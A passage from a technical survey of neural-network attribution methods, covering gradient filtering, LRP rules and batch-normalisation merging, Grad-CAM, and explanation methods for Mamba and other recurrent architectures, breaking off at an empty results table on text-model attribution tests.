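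They chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score, which is the insertion test score minus the deletion test score. The insertion test is the reverse of the deletion test. It adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and tracks how fast the predicted probability rises. The table shows results on a separate set of 1,280 images, before and after filtering. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network and ViT is a transformer.

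| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient (saliency) | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient×input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies of the image) | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| RISE (random masking, no gradients) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

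On ResNet50, filtering closed much of the gap to RISE. Filtered gradient×input took 0.77 seconds for 100 images, compared with 626 seconds for RISE. The gains on the other two networks were mostly smaller, and integrated gradients got worse on ConvNeXt.

Choosing the cut-off with the same score used to measure success favours the method, even when it is tested on new images. Smoothness alone probably doesn't raise the score, since in a control experiment random smooth maps scored −0.018 and random scattered ones 0.041. The size of the gain does depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of zeros, the improvement on ResNet50 shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 for SmoothGrad and from 0.07 to 0.01 for integrated gradients.

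They also argue that the high frequencies carry little information, because the filtered gradient predicted the effect of changing the image almost as well as the original gradient. This result depends on the kind of change tested. The high-frequency part of the gradient contributes little to the predicted effect of a smooth change, so testing with smooth changes cannot show whether that part matters.

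Filtering a gradient can make the resulting attributions inaccurate. For example, the function $F = 2x_1 + 2x_3$ ignores its second and fourth inputs, and its gradient is $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. Strong smoothing turns this into $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. For the input $(3, 3, 3, 3)$, the contributions change from 6, 0, 6 and 0 to 3 each, which preserves the total but assigns contributions to two inputs the function does not use. For the input $(3, 1, 3, 1)$, the total also changes, from 12 to 8. Filtered scores can be better for finding the object in an image, but they no longer account exactly for the output.

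### Biases and batch normalisation

Biases can absorb a large part of the relevance in LRP. If a neuron has input terms 3 and −1 and a bias of 2, its output is 4. LRP's epsilon rule, with $\varepsilon$ set to zero, assigns scores of 3 and −1 to the inputs and 2 to the bias, so the input scores cover only half the output. With a bias of −1.5, the output is 0.5, but the input scores still sum to 2, four times the output. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because it explains differences from a reference, and biases cancel in those differences. Their effect remains in the reference output, which DeepLIFT does not explain.

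Batch normalisation is another source of biases. During training, it subtracts the mean of a channel over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, which makes training more stable. It then applies a learned scale $w_{BN}$ and shift $b_{BN}$. After training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ are fixed, so the layer is a simple linear function with a bias:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = s\,(z - \mu) + b_{BN}, \qquad s = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}$$

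Some LRP rules give different results depending on whether the normalisation is a separate layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) mentions two options, which are to turn the normalisation into a 1×1 convolution, which processes each position separately, or to merge it with a neighbouring layer. For example, suppose a convolution adds the terms 3 and −2.5 to return 0.5, and the normalisation then doubles this and adds 1 to return 2. Merging the two gives a single layer with the terms 6 and −5 and a bias of 1, which also returns 2.

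The next table shows two LRP rules applied to both versions. The positive-only rule divides relevance among positive terms, including a positive bias, and ignores negative ones.

| Rule and version | First input | Second input | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$, separate layers | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$, merged layer | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Positive-only rule, separate layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
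| Positive-only rule, merged layer | 1.71 | 0 | 0.29 |

The epsilon rule gives the same scores for both versions because, without $\varepsilon$, it follows the gradient, which depends only on the function. The positive-only rule compares the bias with the net sum of 1 in the first version and with the positive term of 6 in the second.

Merging also affects DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, but not its Rescale rule. With a zero reference, a separate normalisation layer receives only the net change of +0.5 and outputs +1. Under the Linear rule in the DeepLIFT paper, the next ReLU then receives one positive change and no negative one, so RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale. After merging, the ReLU receives +6 and −5, which RevealCancel can treat separately.

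### Merging normalisation into neighbouring layers

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed merging each normalisation layer with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer before applying LRP. When the normalisation follows a layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the new parameters are

$$w_{\text{new}} = s\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = s\,(b - \mu) + b_{BN}$$

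Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) extended this to more complicated networks in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. Such restructuring does not change the network's outputs, and they call it canonisation because it gives equivalent networks the same standard form.

Merging is harder when normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the image with zeros. Those zeros do not receive the shift, so the merged bias would have to be different near the border, which a standard convolution does not allow. In DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, a ReLU also separates the normalisation from the convolution. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalisation and the ReLU. For a positive scale $s$, they replace the ReLU with $\max(z, t)$, where $t$ is the value that the normalisation maps to zero. The normalisation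 then comes directly before the convolution and can merge with it.

EfficientNet, another image classifier, also multiplies activations together. Its squeeze-and-excitation modules scale each channel by a factor that the network calculates from the image, much like a gate in an LSTM. Some convolutional networks therefore also have the problem of dividing credit at a gate, and Pahde and colleagues apply the signal-take-all rule to these modules.

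The experiment used two sets of LRP rules on ImageNet photographs from 50 randomly chosen classes. Epsilon-plus uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in convolutional layers. Alpha2-beta1 counts positive shares twice and subtracts negative shares once. Faithfulness measures how far the class score falls when the most relevant regions are blurred. Localisation is the fraction of relevance inside a box around the object. Each entry shows the score before and after merging.

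| Network | Epsilon-plus, faithfulness | Epsilon-plus, localisation | Alpha2-beta1, faithfulness | Alpha2-beta1, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 |

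Merging helped most on DenseNet and improved localisation in seven of the eight cases, but it did not change ResNet-18's faithfulness scores. Localisation is the weaker measure because a classifier may rely on something outside the bounding box, such as the copyright tag in the horse pictures.

The exception is EfficientNet with the alpha2-beta1 rules. Pahde and colleagues conclude that these rules suit the network poorly, but the rules scored 0.29 before merging, slightly more than epsilon-plus. The drop must therefore come from combining the rules with the merged layers. Merging removes one arbitrary influence on the map but does not guarantee a better map.

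### Different LRP rules at different depths

Epsilon-plus is one of several schemes that use different rules for early and late layers, because the epsilon rule can produce large scores of opposite sign when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has the terms 3 and −2.9 and receives a relevance of 1. With $\varepsilon$ set to zero, the epsilon rule divides each term by their sum of 0.1, so the inputs get 30 and −29. These scores are correct in that they follow the gradient, but over many layers such values produce a noisy map.

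The gamma rule dampens this by giving extra weight to positive connections:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma\,w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma\,w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the neuron's inputs get 1.94 and −0.94 instead of 30 and −29. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches the positive-only rule, which gives 1 and 0.

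Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers at the top and the last convolutional layers. They recommend the gamma rule or a related one for the lower convolutional layers, because the effect of a single pixel is hard to separate from that of its neighbours after so many nonlinear steps. The first layer needs a different rule because the gamma rule assumes positive inputs, and pixel values can be negative after preprocessing.

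They also argue theoretically that each rule corresponds to an expansion around a reference point for the neuron's inputs, and that the expansion describes the actual input better when this point is closer to it. Without $\varepsilon$, the reference point is zero. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 for the neuron with an output of 2 from the first section moves the reference point to a fifth of the actual activations, which is why its relevances fell by a fifth.

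The gamma rule produces smoother maps, but it shrinks the negative scores of inputs that lowered the output, and the positive-only rule removes those scores entirely. Total relevance is still conserved, but the scores no longer measure how much each input raised or lowered the output. The epsilon rule is noisier but better for finding what counted against a prediction.

The best amount and placement of damping depend on the goal. Pahde and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$ in each of four groups of layers in VGG-13, with and without merged normalisation, making 2,592 settings in all. High values in the lowest layers improved faithfulness, localisation and conciseness, but each measure had a different best setting overall. Merging the normalisation also changed the best value of $\gamma$ in the lowest layers. Results from image classifiers may not apply to other tasks, since Samek and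 colleagues report that the epsilon rule works well on a convolutional network for text.

### RevealCancel and Rescale in the DNA simulation

DeepLIFT also benefited from using different rules at different depths in the simulation with the GATA1 and TAL1 binding patterns. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer to compare three options: Rescale in all layers, RevealCancel in all layers, and Rescale in the convolutional layers combined with RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

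Mixing rules, with RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer, gave less noise than using RevealCancel in every layer. RevealCancel helps in the fully connected layer because that layer has to detect both patterns together, which resembles taking the minimum of two inputs. Each convolutional filter, by contrast, should respond to a pattern and ignore everything else.

For example, a filter with a bias of −2 might be applied at a position without its pattern. Compared with the reference, its inputs change its sum by +4 and −3, so the total is −1. The ReLU returns zero both here and for the reference, so Rescale assigns nothing to the inputs. RevealCancel instead averages the effect of each part over the two orders in which the parts can be added. The positive part raises the output by 2 if it is added first and has no effect if it is added second, so it gets 1. The negative part gets −1.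 These attributions sum to zero, but both appear in the map as evidence where the filter did not respond.

The evidence for the mixture is fairly thin, consisting mainly of plots and example sequences from one simulation. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found instead that using Rescale in some of the layers made the results worse. A filter there may be inactive because two strokes cancel, and their separate effects could then be informative.

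The mixture became the default for genomics in the DeepLIFT code. It is difficult to use with current networks because Captum, DeepSHAP and DeepExplain do not support RevealCancel. The original code does, but its developers tested it with TensorFlow 1.14, from 2019.

### Why Grad-CAM stops at a late layer

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids the lower layers altogether. It takes the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and calculates a weight for each from the average gradient over all $Z$ positions:

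$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{pq}}, \qquad L_{pq} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{pq}\Big)$$

The map $L$ is then enlarged to the size of the image. The gradient never passes through the earlier pooling and strided layers, so they cannot add their grid patterns to the map. Averaging gradients over positions has the same drawback described for filter scores, because gradients of opposite sign at different positions cancel.

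Many networks, including ResNet50, follow the last convolutional layer with average pooling and one linear layer. Each channel's gradient is then the same at every position, so Grad-CAM without its final ReLU is gradient×input applied to the last convolutional layer. Its values add up to the class score minus the bias. The ReLU removes the negative values, which count against the class, so the displayed map no longer adds up to this total.

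The main loss is resolution. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 7 by 7 positions, so each value in the map stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the map smooths it without adding detail. Multiplying it by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients at ReLUs, restores fine lines, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the result can miss inputs that count against the class.

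Grad-CAM also assumes that a feature in the last layer describes the pixels at the same position in the image, but the architecture does not guarantee this. A filter with the weights $(1, 0, 0)$ copies each value from its left neighbour, so three such filters in a row move a feature three positions to the right. If positions are 32 pixels apart, Grad-CAM would place the evidence 96 pixels from its source, whereas gradient×input would trace it back through the connections to the correct place. Training is unlikely to produce such a consistent shift, but a unit in a late layer can draw on a much larger area than the block of pixels at its position, and the enlarged map does not show which part of that area it used.

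Despite these limits, Grad-CAM had a faithfulness score of 0.31 on ResNet50 in tests by Muzellec and colleagues, well above the 0.20 of unfiltered gradient×input and equal to filtered integrated gradients. On ConvNeXt it scored only 0.03, although most methods did poorly on that network. The DeepLIFT README similarly suggests that, for some image tasks, computing contributions for a higher convolutional layer may work better than for pixels. The scores are then still contributions in the usual sense, but to features of the image instead of its pixels.

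## State-space models: the recurrent problem in current architectures

Most large language models process text with attention, which compares every position with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this by returning to recurrence. Like an LSTM, they carry a fixed-size state and update it once per step, but their update is simpler and allows efficient parallel training. The best-known design is Mamba, from 2023. VMamba applies it to images and VideoMamba to video, while RWKV and Griffin use related recurrences for text. Hybrid models, such as the language model Jamba and the image model MambaVision, combine recurrent layers with attention layers.

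A Mamba block contains a short convolution, a recurrence whose coefficients depend on the input, and a gate, so it combines several of the attribution problems described earlier. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), few studies have examined explanation methods for Mamba thoroughly.

### The selective recurrence

The core of a Mamba block updates a state $h_t$ from an input $x_t$ and reads an output $y_t$ from it:

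$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

The coefficient $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ sets how much of the input enters, and $C_t$ sets how the layer reads the state. They correspond roughly to the forget, input and output gates of an LSTM. Mamba computes all three from the current input, which is why its recurrence is called selective. A positive step size $\Delta_t$ links two of them:

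$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t\,\tilde{B}_t$$

Here $A$ is fixed after training and $\tilde{B}_t$ is a linear function of the input. The step size controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it weights the new input. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 retains 90% of the old state and multiplies $\tilde{B}_t$ by 0.1, while a step size of 2 retains 14% and multiplies $\tilde{B}_t$ by 2.

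Unlike an LSTM, the layer has no tanh between steps, and its coefficients do not depend on the previous state. Within one layer, an early input can therefore change how the recurrence handles a later one only through the convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it. The early input can also change how the next layer's recurrence handles later positions, because that layer's inputs already contain information from earlier ones.

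### Unrolling the recurrence into a matrix

With an initial state of zero, substituting the update into itself gives every output as a weighted sum of the inputs so far. For three steps:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} C_1B_1 & 0 & 0\\ C_2A_2B_1 & C_2B_2 & 0\\ C_3A_3A_2B_1 & C_3A_3B_2 & C_3B_3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row resembles a row of attention weights in a transformer because it lists how much each input contributes to one output. But these weights can be negative, they don't have to add up to 1, and every channel has its own matrix.

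The matrix describes a single run, because changing an input also changes the coefficients. Suppose that $B_t$ and $C_t$ are always 1 and that $A_2 = 0.9 - 0.8x_2$, so a large second input erases the memory. For the inputs $(4, 1)$, $A_2$ is 0.1 and the output is $0.1 \cdot 4 + 1 = 1.4$. The matrix gives the inputs contributions of 0.4 and 1. If the second input were 0, $A_2$ would be 0.9 and the output would be $0.9 \cdot 4 = 3.6$. The second input therefore lowered the output by 2.2, even though the matrix gives it a contribution of 1.

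| Method | First input, 4 | Second input, 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled matrix with fixed coefficients | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Gradient×input | 0.4 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients, zero reference | 2 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

The matrix and the Shapley value both satisfy conservation, but they give different answers about whether the second input raised the output. The matrix attributes to that input only the effect of what it added to the state, while the Shapley value also includes half of the effect of the erasure.

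### Implicit attention

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) used the unrolled matrix to apply transformer explanation methods to Mamba. One can read off the row for the position that the classifier uses, multiply the matrices of successive layers (attention rollout), or weight the matrices by gradients to get a map for a particular class.

Their matrix covered only the recurrence. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended it to most of the block:

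$$y = H x, \qquad H = G\,\alpha\,S\,M$$

The factors apply from right to left. $M$ applies the convolution, and $S$ multiplies each value $v$ by $\sigma(v)$, the sigmoid part of the SiLU activation $\mathrm{SiLU}(v) = v\,\sigma(v)$. Then $\alpha$ applies the unrolled recurrence, and $G$ multiplies each output by its gate. The formula ignores biases. All the factors except $M$ depend on the input, but the method treats them as fixed once it has computed them.

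The extension improved the maps. Wolf and colleagues tested Vision Mamba, an image classifier, by masking pixels in order of their gradient-weighted scores and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they masked the highest-scoring pixels first, the area fell from 16.6 with the older matrix to 11.4, where lower is better. When they masked the lowest-scoring pixels first, it rose from 39.6 to 51.3, where higher is better. On a reasoning dataset for language models, the error when removing the least relevant words fell by 10% and 13% for two sizes of Mamba.

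They also removed parts of the formula and measured how well the maps overlapped with the outline of the object:

| Parts included in the matrix | Overlap with the object (mean IoU, %) |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5 |
| All except the SiLU activation | 62.4 |
| All except the gate | 55.8 |
| Recurrence only | 53.2 |
| All except the convolution | 50.6 |

The gate and the convolution clearly matter, at least for finding the object. The convolution smooths the map by spreading credit over neighbouring positions, and part of its benefit may come from this smoothing. Ali and colleagues' versions of the gradient-weighted and rollout maps also contain no negative values, so they cannot show evidence against a class.

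Having a separate matrix for each channel makes memory a practical obstacle. For a 16-frame clip, Trędowicz and colleagues calculate that storing the matrices of a single VideoMamba block would take 56 GB, and storing those of the whole network would take 1.3 TB. If a classifier reads only one position, only one row of each matrix is needed, which takes far less space.

### MambaLRP

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from gradient×input and changes the gradient at operations that do not conserve the total score. Apart from normalisation layers, for which LRP already had a rule, the paper identifies these operations as the SiLU activation, the selective recurrence and the gate.

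At a SiLU activation, gradient×input also includes the slope of the sigmoid, which adds a term proportional to $\sigma'(v)\,v^2$. For $v = -2$, the activation returns −0.24 but gradient×input gives +0.18. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(v)$ as a constant and gets −0.24, which is equivalent to using LRP's factor $f(v)/v$. For SiLU, this factor equals $\sigma(v)$, so it is bounded, unlike the factor for a sigmoid.

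In the recurrence, gradient×input includes the derivatives of $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. In the example above, the derivative of $A_2$ adds $4 \cdot (-0.8) \cdot 1 = -3.2$ to the second input's score, which lowers it from 1.4 to −1.8. MambaLRP treats the three coefficients as constants. Within the recurrence, its scores are therefore those of the unrolled matrix, and they also leave out the effect of an input erasing the memory.

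At the gate, the block multiplies the recurrence's output $z_A$ by a second branch $z_B = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Linear}(x))$, and gradient×input counts the product twice. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$$

This halves both derivatives, so each branch receives half the relevance. In PyTorch, a developer can implement all these rules by detaching the constant quantities from the gradient and then running ordinary gradient×input. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with fast kernels, an explanation took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for integrated gradients.

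Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules by masking inputs step by step and plotting the score of the predicted class. They took the area under the curve when masking the least relevant inputs first and subtracted the area when masking the most relevant first, so a random ranking scores about 0. On Vision Mamba, MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for the original implicit-attention method, 2.55 for LRP without the new rules, 1.22 for integrated gradients and −0.02 for gradient×input. MambaLRP also came first on four text datasets. The comparison did not include the extended matrix of Wolf and colleagues.

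The next table shows what happened when they removed or replaced individual rules.

| Version | Film reviews (SST-2) | Images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| No rule for SiLU | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| No rule for the gate | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Gate treated as a constant | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| No rule for the recurrence | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The rule for the recurrence matters by far the most. But it was compared with the plain gradient, so the result shows that the gradient is a poor way to assign credit to the coefficients, not that they should be assigned none.

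When a Mamba model summarised texts of up to 8,192 tokens, relevance was concentrated on the last few tokens, but some went to much earlier ones, such as previous dates when the model was about to write a year. In another test, a model had to find a passkey, 6300, in a long filler text that also mentioned a key to "room 6300". The model gave the right digits, so an accuracy test would count the answer as correct, but the scores attributed the digits to the room number. Changing the room number and rerunning the model would directly test this attribution.

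### Why the gate rules give opposite results

MambaLRP's gate rule is the equal-halves rule, which did badly on LSTMs. The signal-take-all rule, which treats the gate as a constant, did best on LSTMs. On Mamba it did worse than using no gate rule, even though it conserves relevance. Without a gate rule, both branches receive the full relevance, so the split between them is still equal. But relevance is not conserved, and each block counts twice relative to the residual connection, which carries the block's input past it unchanged.

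Much of the conflict comes from where the rules apply. Holding $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant is the signal-take-all rule, so MambaLRP uses that rule inside the recurrence and equal halves only at the gate that follows it. The LSTM experiments also applied equal halves at the forget gate, which acts at every time step, so early inputs lost half their credit again at each step. Mamba's gate avoids this repeated halving because it acts once per block, regardless of sequence length.

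Mamba's gate also differs from the sigmoid gate that the Taylor argument for signal-take-all relied on. Unlike a sigmoid, it can exceed 1, be slightly negative, or equal exactly zero, which happens when its input sum is zero. Zero is therefore a natural reference for both branches, and with zero references the Shapley split gives half to each branch.

An experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues provides direct evidence that Mamba's gate carries content. They ran one video clip through VideoMamba while replacing selected internal values with those from another clip. When they transplanted only the gates, the network predicted the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on the Something-Something dataset and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they transplanted the step size and the other selective coefficients instead, the rates were 2% and 0%. They tested only 40 pairs from each dataset and one architecture,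 but the difference is too large to be chance.

Trędowicz and colleagues take this as support for their attribution method, READ, which keeps the gate's value by treating it as a fixed scaling factor. But READ gives the frames that determined this value no credit for it. In a late block, the gate at the position the classifier reads can depend on the whole clip, because earlier blocks have already combined information from all the frames. The experiment therefore seems to support giving the gate's inputs a share of the credit.

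Differences in testing could still explain part of the reversal. The LSTM rules were tested on an arithmetic task with known answers and by word deletion, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gate rules for Mamba only by masking inputs on two datasets. Training a Mamba network on the subtraction task and applying equal halves only to an LSTM's output gate would help separate the explanations. For now, the position and form of the gate seem the better explanation, because they account for the results on both architectures.

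### Giving the coefficients a share

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) extends DeepLIFT to VMamba and assigns credit to the input-dependent coefficients. When two changing quantities are multiplied, its rule splits the joint term equally between them, which gives each factor its Shapley value for that product. In the earlier example, $A_2$ changes from 0.9 to 0.1 and the first state from 0 to 4, so the joint term is $-0.8 \cdot 4 = -3.2$. The coefficient gets half of this, −1.6. Since $A_2$ depends only on the second input, that input's total is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, which equals its Shapley value.

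The term that enters the state is the product of the step size $\Delta_t$, the coefficient $\tilde{B}_t$ and the input. The symmetric rule splits each two-way joint term equally between its two factors and the three-way term equally among all three. When Kakati and Puhan left out the joint terms, the scores added up to −0.7% of the change in the class score instead of 100%. When they assigned each joint term to whichever factor changed last, the total was right, but the pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.83 to 0.85 with those of the symmetric rule.

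On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with masked pixels set to the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller of two VMamba models and MambaLRP 3.88. On the larger model, the scores were 3.81 and 3.72. With blurred pixels instead, the two methods were about equal. The results from the set of pictures used for tuning suggest that the advantage has little to do with the coefficients:

| Method and reference | No damping, $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.25$ |
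|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.89 | 3.85 |
| MambaLIFT, mean-colour reference | 2.05 | 3.82 |
| MambaLIFT, average over four noise references | 2.79 | 4.07 |

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the gamma rule in the convolutional layers. With a mean-colour reference and $\gamma = 0.25$, MambaLIFT did no better than MambaLRP. Most of MambaLIFT's advantage came from the noise references, and damping in the convolutions made a larger difference than either.

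MambaLIFT satisfies conservation almost exactly, while MambaLRP's totals typically missed the class score by 31% on the smaller model, because biases and the shifts in normalisation layers absorbed relevance. Yet near-exact conservation did not make the scores good predictors of what happens when part of the network changes. When Kakati and Puhan reset one mechanism at a time to its reference value, the rank correlation between the mechanism's score and the effect of the reset was 0.29 for the content entering the state, −0.09 for the selective coefficients and −0.11 for the memory.

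Some mismatch is unavoidable. In the small example, $A_2$ scores −1.6, but resetting it to 0.9 would change the effect of the whole joint term, −3.2. A negative correlation is harder to explain and suggests not using these scores to decide which mechanism to alter.

The choice of reference also strongly affected the explanations. Maps made with a black reference and with a mean-colour reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11, although both satisfied conservation. The memory's share of the output was 10%, 30% or 56%, depending on the reference. Computing an explanation with four references, one after another, took 8.7 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. The VMamba models tested had no output gate, so these results cannot be used to choose between gate rules.

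### Position in the scan

In a recurrent model, credit can also depend on the order in which it reads its input. VideoMamba reads a clip forwards and backwards, and the classifier uses a special token at the start of the sequence. Only the backward scan reaches this token after the frames. That scan reads the first frame just before the token, so the first frame's contribution decays the least.

On 300 Kinetics-400 clips of 16 frames, MambaLRP scored the first frame highest in 67% of cases, compared with 28% for READ and 6% expected by chance. On clips of pure noise in the Something-Something setting, the correlation between frame score and frame number was −0.72 for MambaLRP and close to zero for READ.

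Trędowicz and colleagues regard this preference as a bias, but it may be partly accurate. If the network retains more of the first frame, that frame should receive more credit, just as late inputs should in a recurrence that forgets earlier ones. The next table shows how well the scores identified frames, or regions within frames, whose removal and restoration changed the prediction. Higher values are better.

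| Dataset | Frames, MambaLRP | Frames, READ | Regions, MambaLRP | Regions, READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.536 | 0.433 |
| COIN | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.564 | 0.467 |

On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranked frames better than READ despite its bias toward the first frame. READ ranked frames better on COIN, a set of instructional videos, but MambaLRP was better at locating important regions on all three datasets. COIN's annotations also mark when each step of a task takes place. READ's highest-scoring frame fell inside the annotated step in 53% to 59% of clips, compared with 44% to 52% for a random frame.

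READ deliberately reduces the effect of position. It divides each frame's score by the square root of the amount of signal that could reach the classifier from that frame, regardless of the frame's content. It also uses only the channels with the largest weights and reduces scores on which different blocks disagree. These steps can help a user find informative frames, but the resulting scores no longer measure contributions to the output.

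READ's clearest advantage over MambaLRP is its lower memory use. MambaLRP has to keep the activations of all blocks for its backward pass, which took 7 GB in a fast implementation. READ can process one block at a time in a single forward pass, in which case it needs only 0.06 GB beyond what the prediction itself uses.

### RWKV, xLSTM and hybrid models

The implicit-attention formula also covers other recurrent layers. In the version of RWKV that Wolf and colleagues analyse, each channel computes a weighted average of the values $v_i$ seen so far:

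$$\frac{\sum_{i \le t} r_i\,v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} r_i}, \qquad r_i = \exp\big(k_i - (t-1-i)\,w\big)\ \text{for } i < t, \qquad r_t = \exp(k_t + u)$$

The decay $w$ and the bonus $u$ for the current position are fixed after training, but $k_i$ depends on the input. After the division, the weights are positive and add up to 1, as in a transformer. An attribution that treats these weights as fixed still omits how each input affects its own weight and, through the denominator, the weights of all the other inputs.

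Wolf and colleagues tested the resulting word scores on classifiers of film reviews, and the scores for RWKV did about as well as those for Mamba and the transformer BERT. They showed only the matrices for Griffin, and only the formulas for RetNet and HGRN. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to suit other models with multiplicative gates, but the choice of rule may depend on the gate. RWKV's gate is a sigmoid, like an LSTM's, so the argument for a zero reference does not apply to it. Griffin's gate is a GELU, which passes through zero like SiLU.

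xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM, combines two types of layer that pose different problems. In its mLSTM layers, the gates depend only on the current input, so one can unroll the memory into a matrix as in Mamba. In its sLSTM layers, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state, and an early word can change how the same layer treats a later one, as in an ordinary LSTM. None of the experiments described above included xLSTM, so how well these attribution rules work on it is an open question.

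For hybrid models, LRP could in principle use MambaLRP's rules in the recurrent layers and existing transformer rules in the attention layers, since conservation in each layer gives conservation overall. Implicit attention could likewise combine matrices from both kinds of layer. *Less is More* (2025) instead describes a method that uses only the model's outputs, not its internal structure, to search for a small set of image regions that supports the prediction. On the hybrid MambaVision, it improved on RISE, the random-masking method, by 60% on the deletion test and 25% on the insertion test, with similar gains on Vision Mamba. The search works for any architecture, but it ranks regions instead of giving contributions that add up to the output.

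## Testing attributions when the right answer is unknown

An attribution may look odd because the method divided the credit badly or because the network relies on something unexpected. In a text classifier that Poerner and colleagues studied, LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence that a message came from an electronics newsgroup. A person who listed the relevant words in that message left the name out. But 11 of its 13 appearances in the collection were in electronics posts, so the network had probably learned to use it. If so, the attribution was right, and the person's list was a poor guide to what the network used.

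For a trained network of realistic size, nobody knows how much each input truly contributes to a prediction. Checking conservation doesn't solve this problem because methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly by using data built so that the relevant inputs are known, deleting inputs and measuring the effect on the output, or randomising the network's weights and checking whether the attributions change.

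### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

The arithmetic tasks described earlier have exact answers but use networks with a single memory cell. Poerner and colleagues designed two tests with approximate answers for larger text models. They compared LSTMs, GRUs, a convolutional network with max pooling, and quasi-recurrent versions of the LSTM and GRU. A quasi-recurrent network computes its gates and candidates by convolution over a few neighbouring words, so only its memory update is recurrent.

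For the first test, they shuffled sentences from newsgroup messages on 20 topics, joined them ten at a time, and had the network classify each mixture. If the network chose electronics, the word with the highest score for electronics should come from an electronics message. They did the same with positive and negative Yelp reviews.

The second test uses Wikipedia sentences that stop just before the verb. The network predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, and when the prediction is correct, the attribution method should give the subject the highest score. In "the link provided by the editor above", a method gets a point if it scores "link" highest, but not if it scores "editor" highest. This test did not include the convolutional network.

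The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method chose a correct word. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the network on 3,000 random fragments of up to six words and fits a linear model to the results.

| Method | Topics: GRU | Topics: LSTM | Topics: quasi-LSTM | Topics: convolutional | Verbs: GRU | Verbs: LSTM | Verbs: quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
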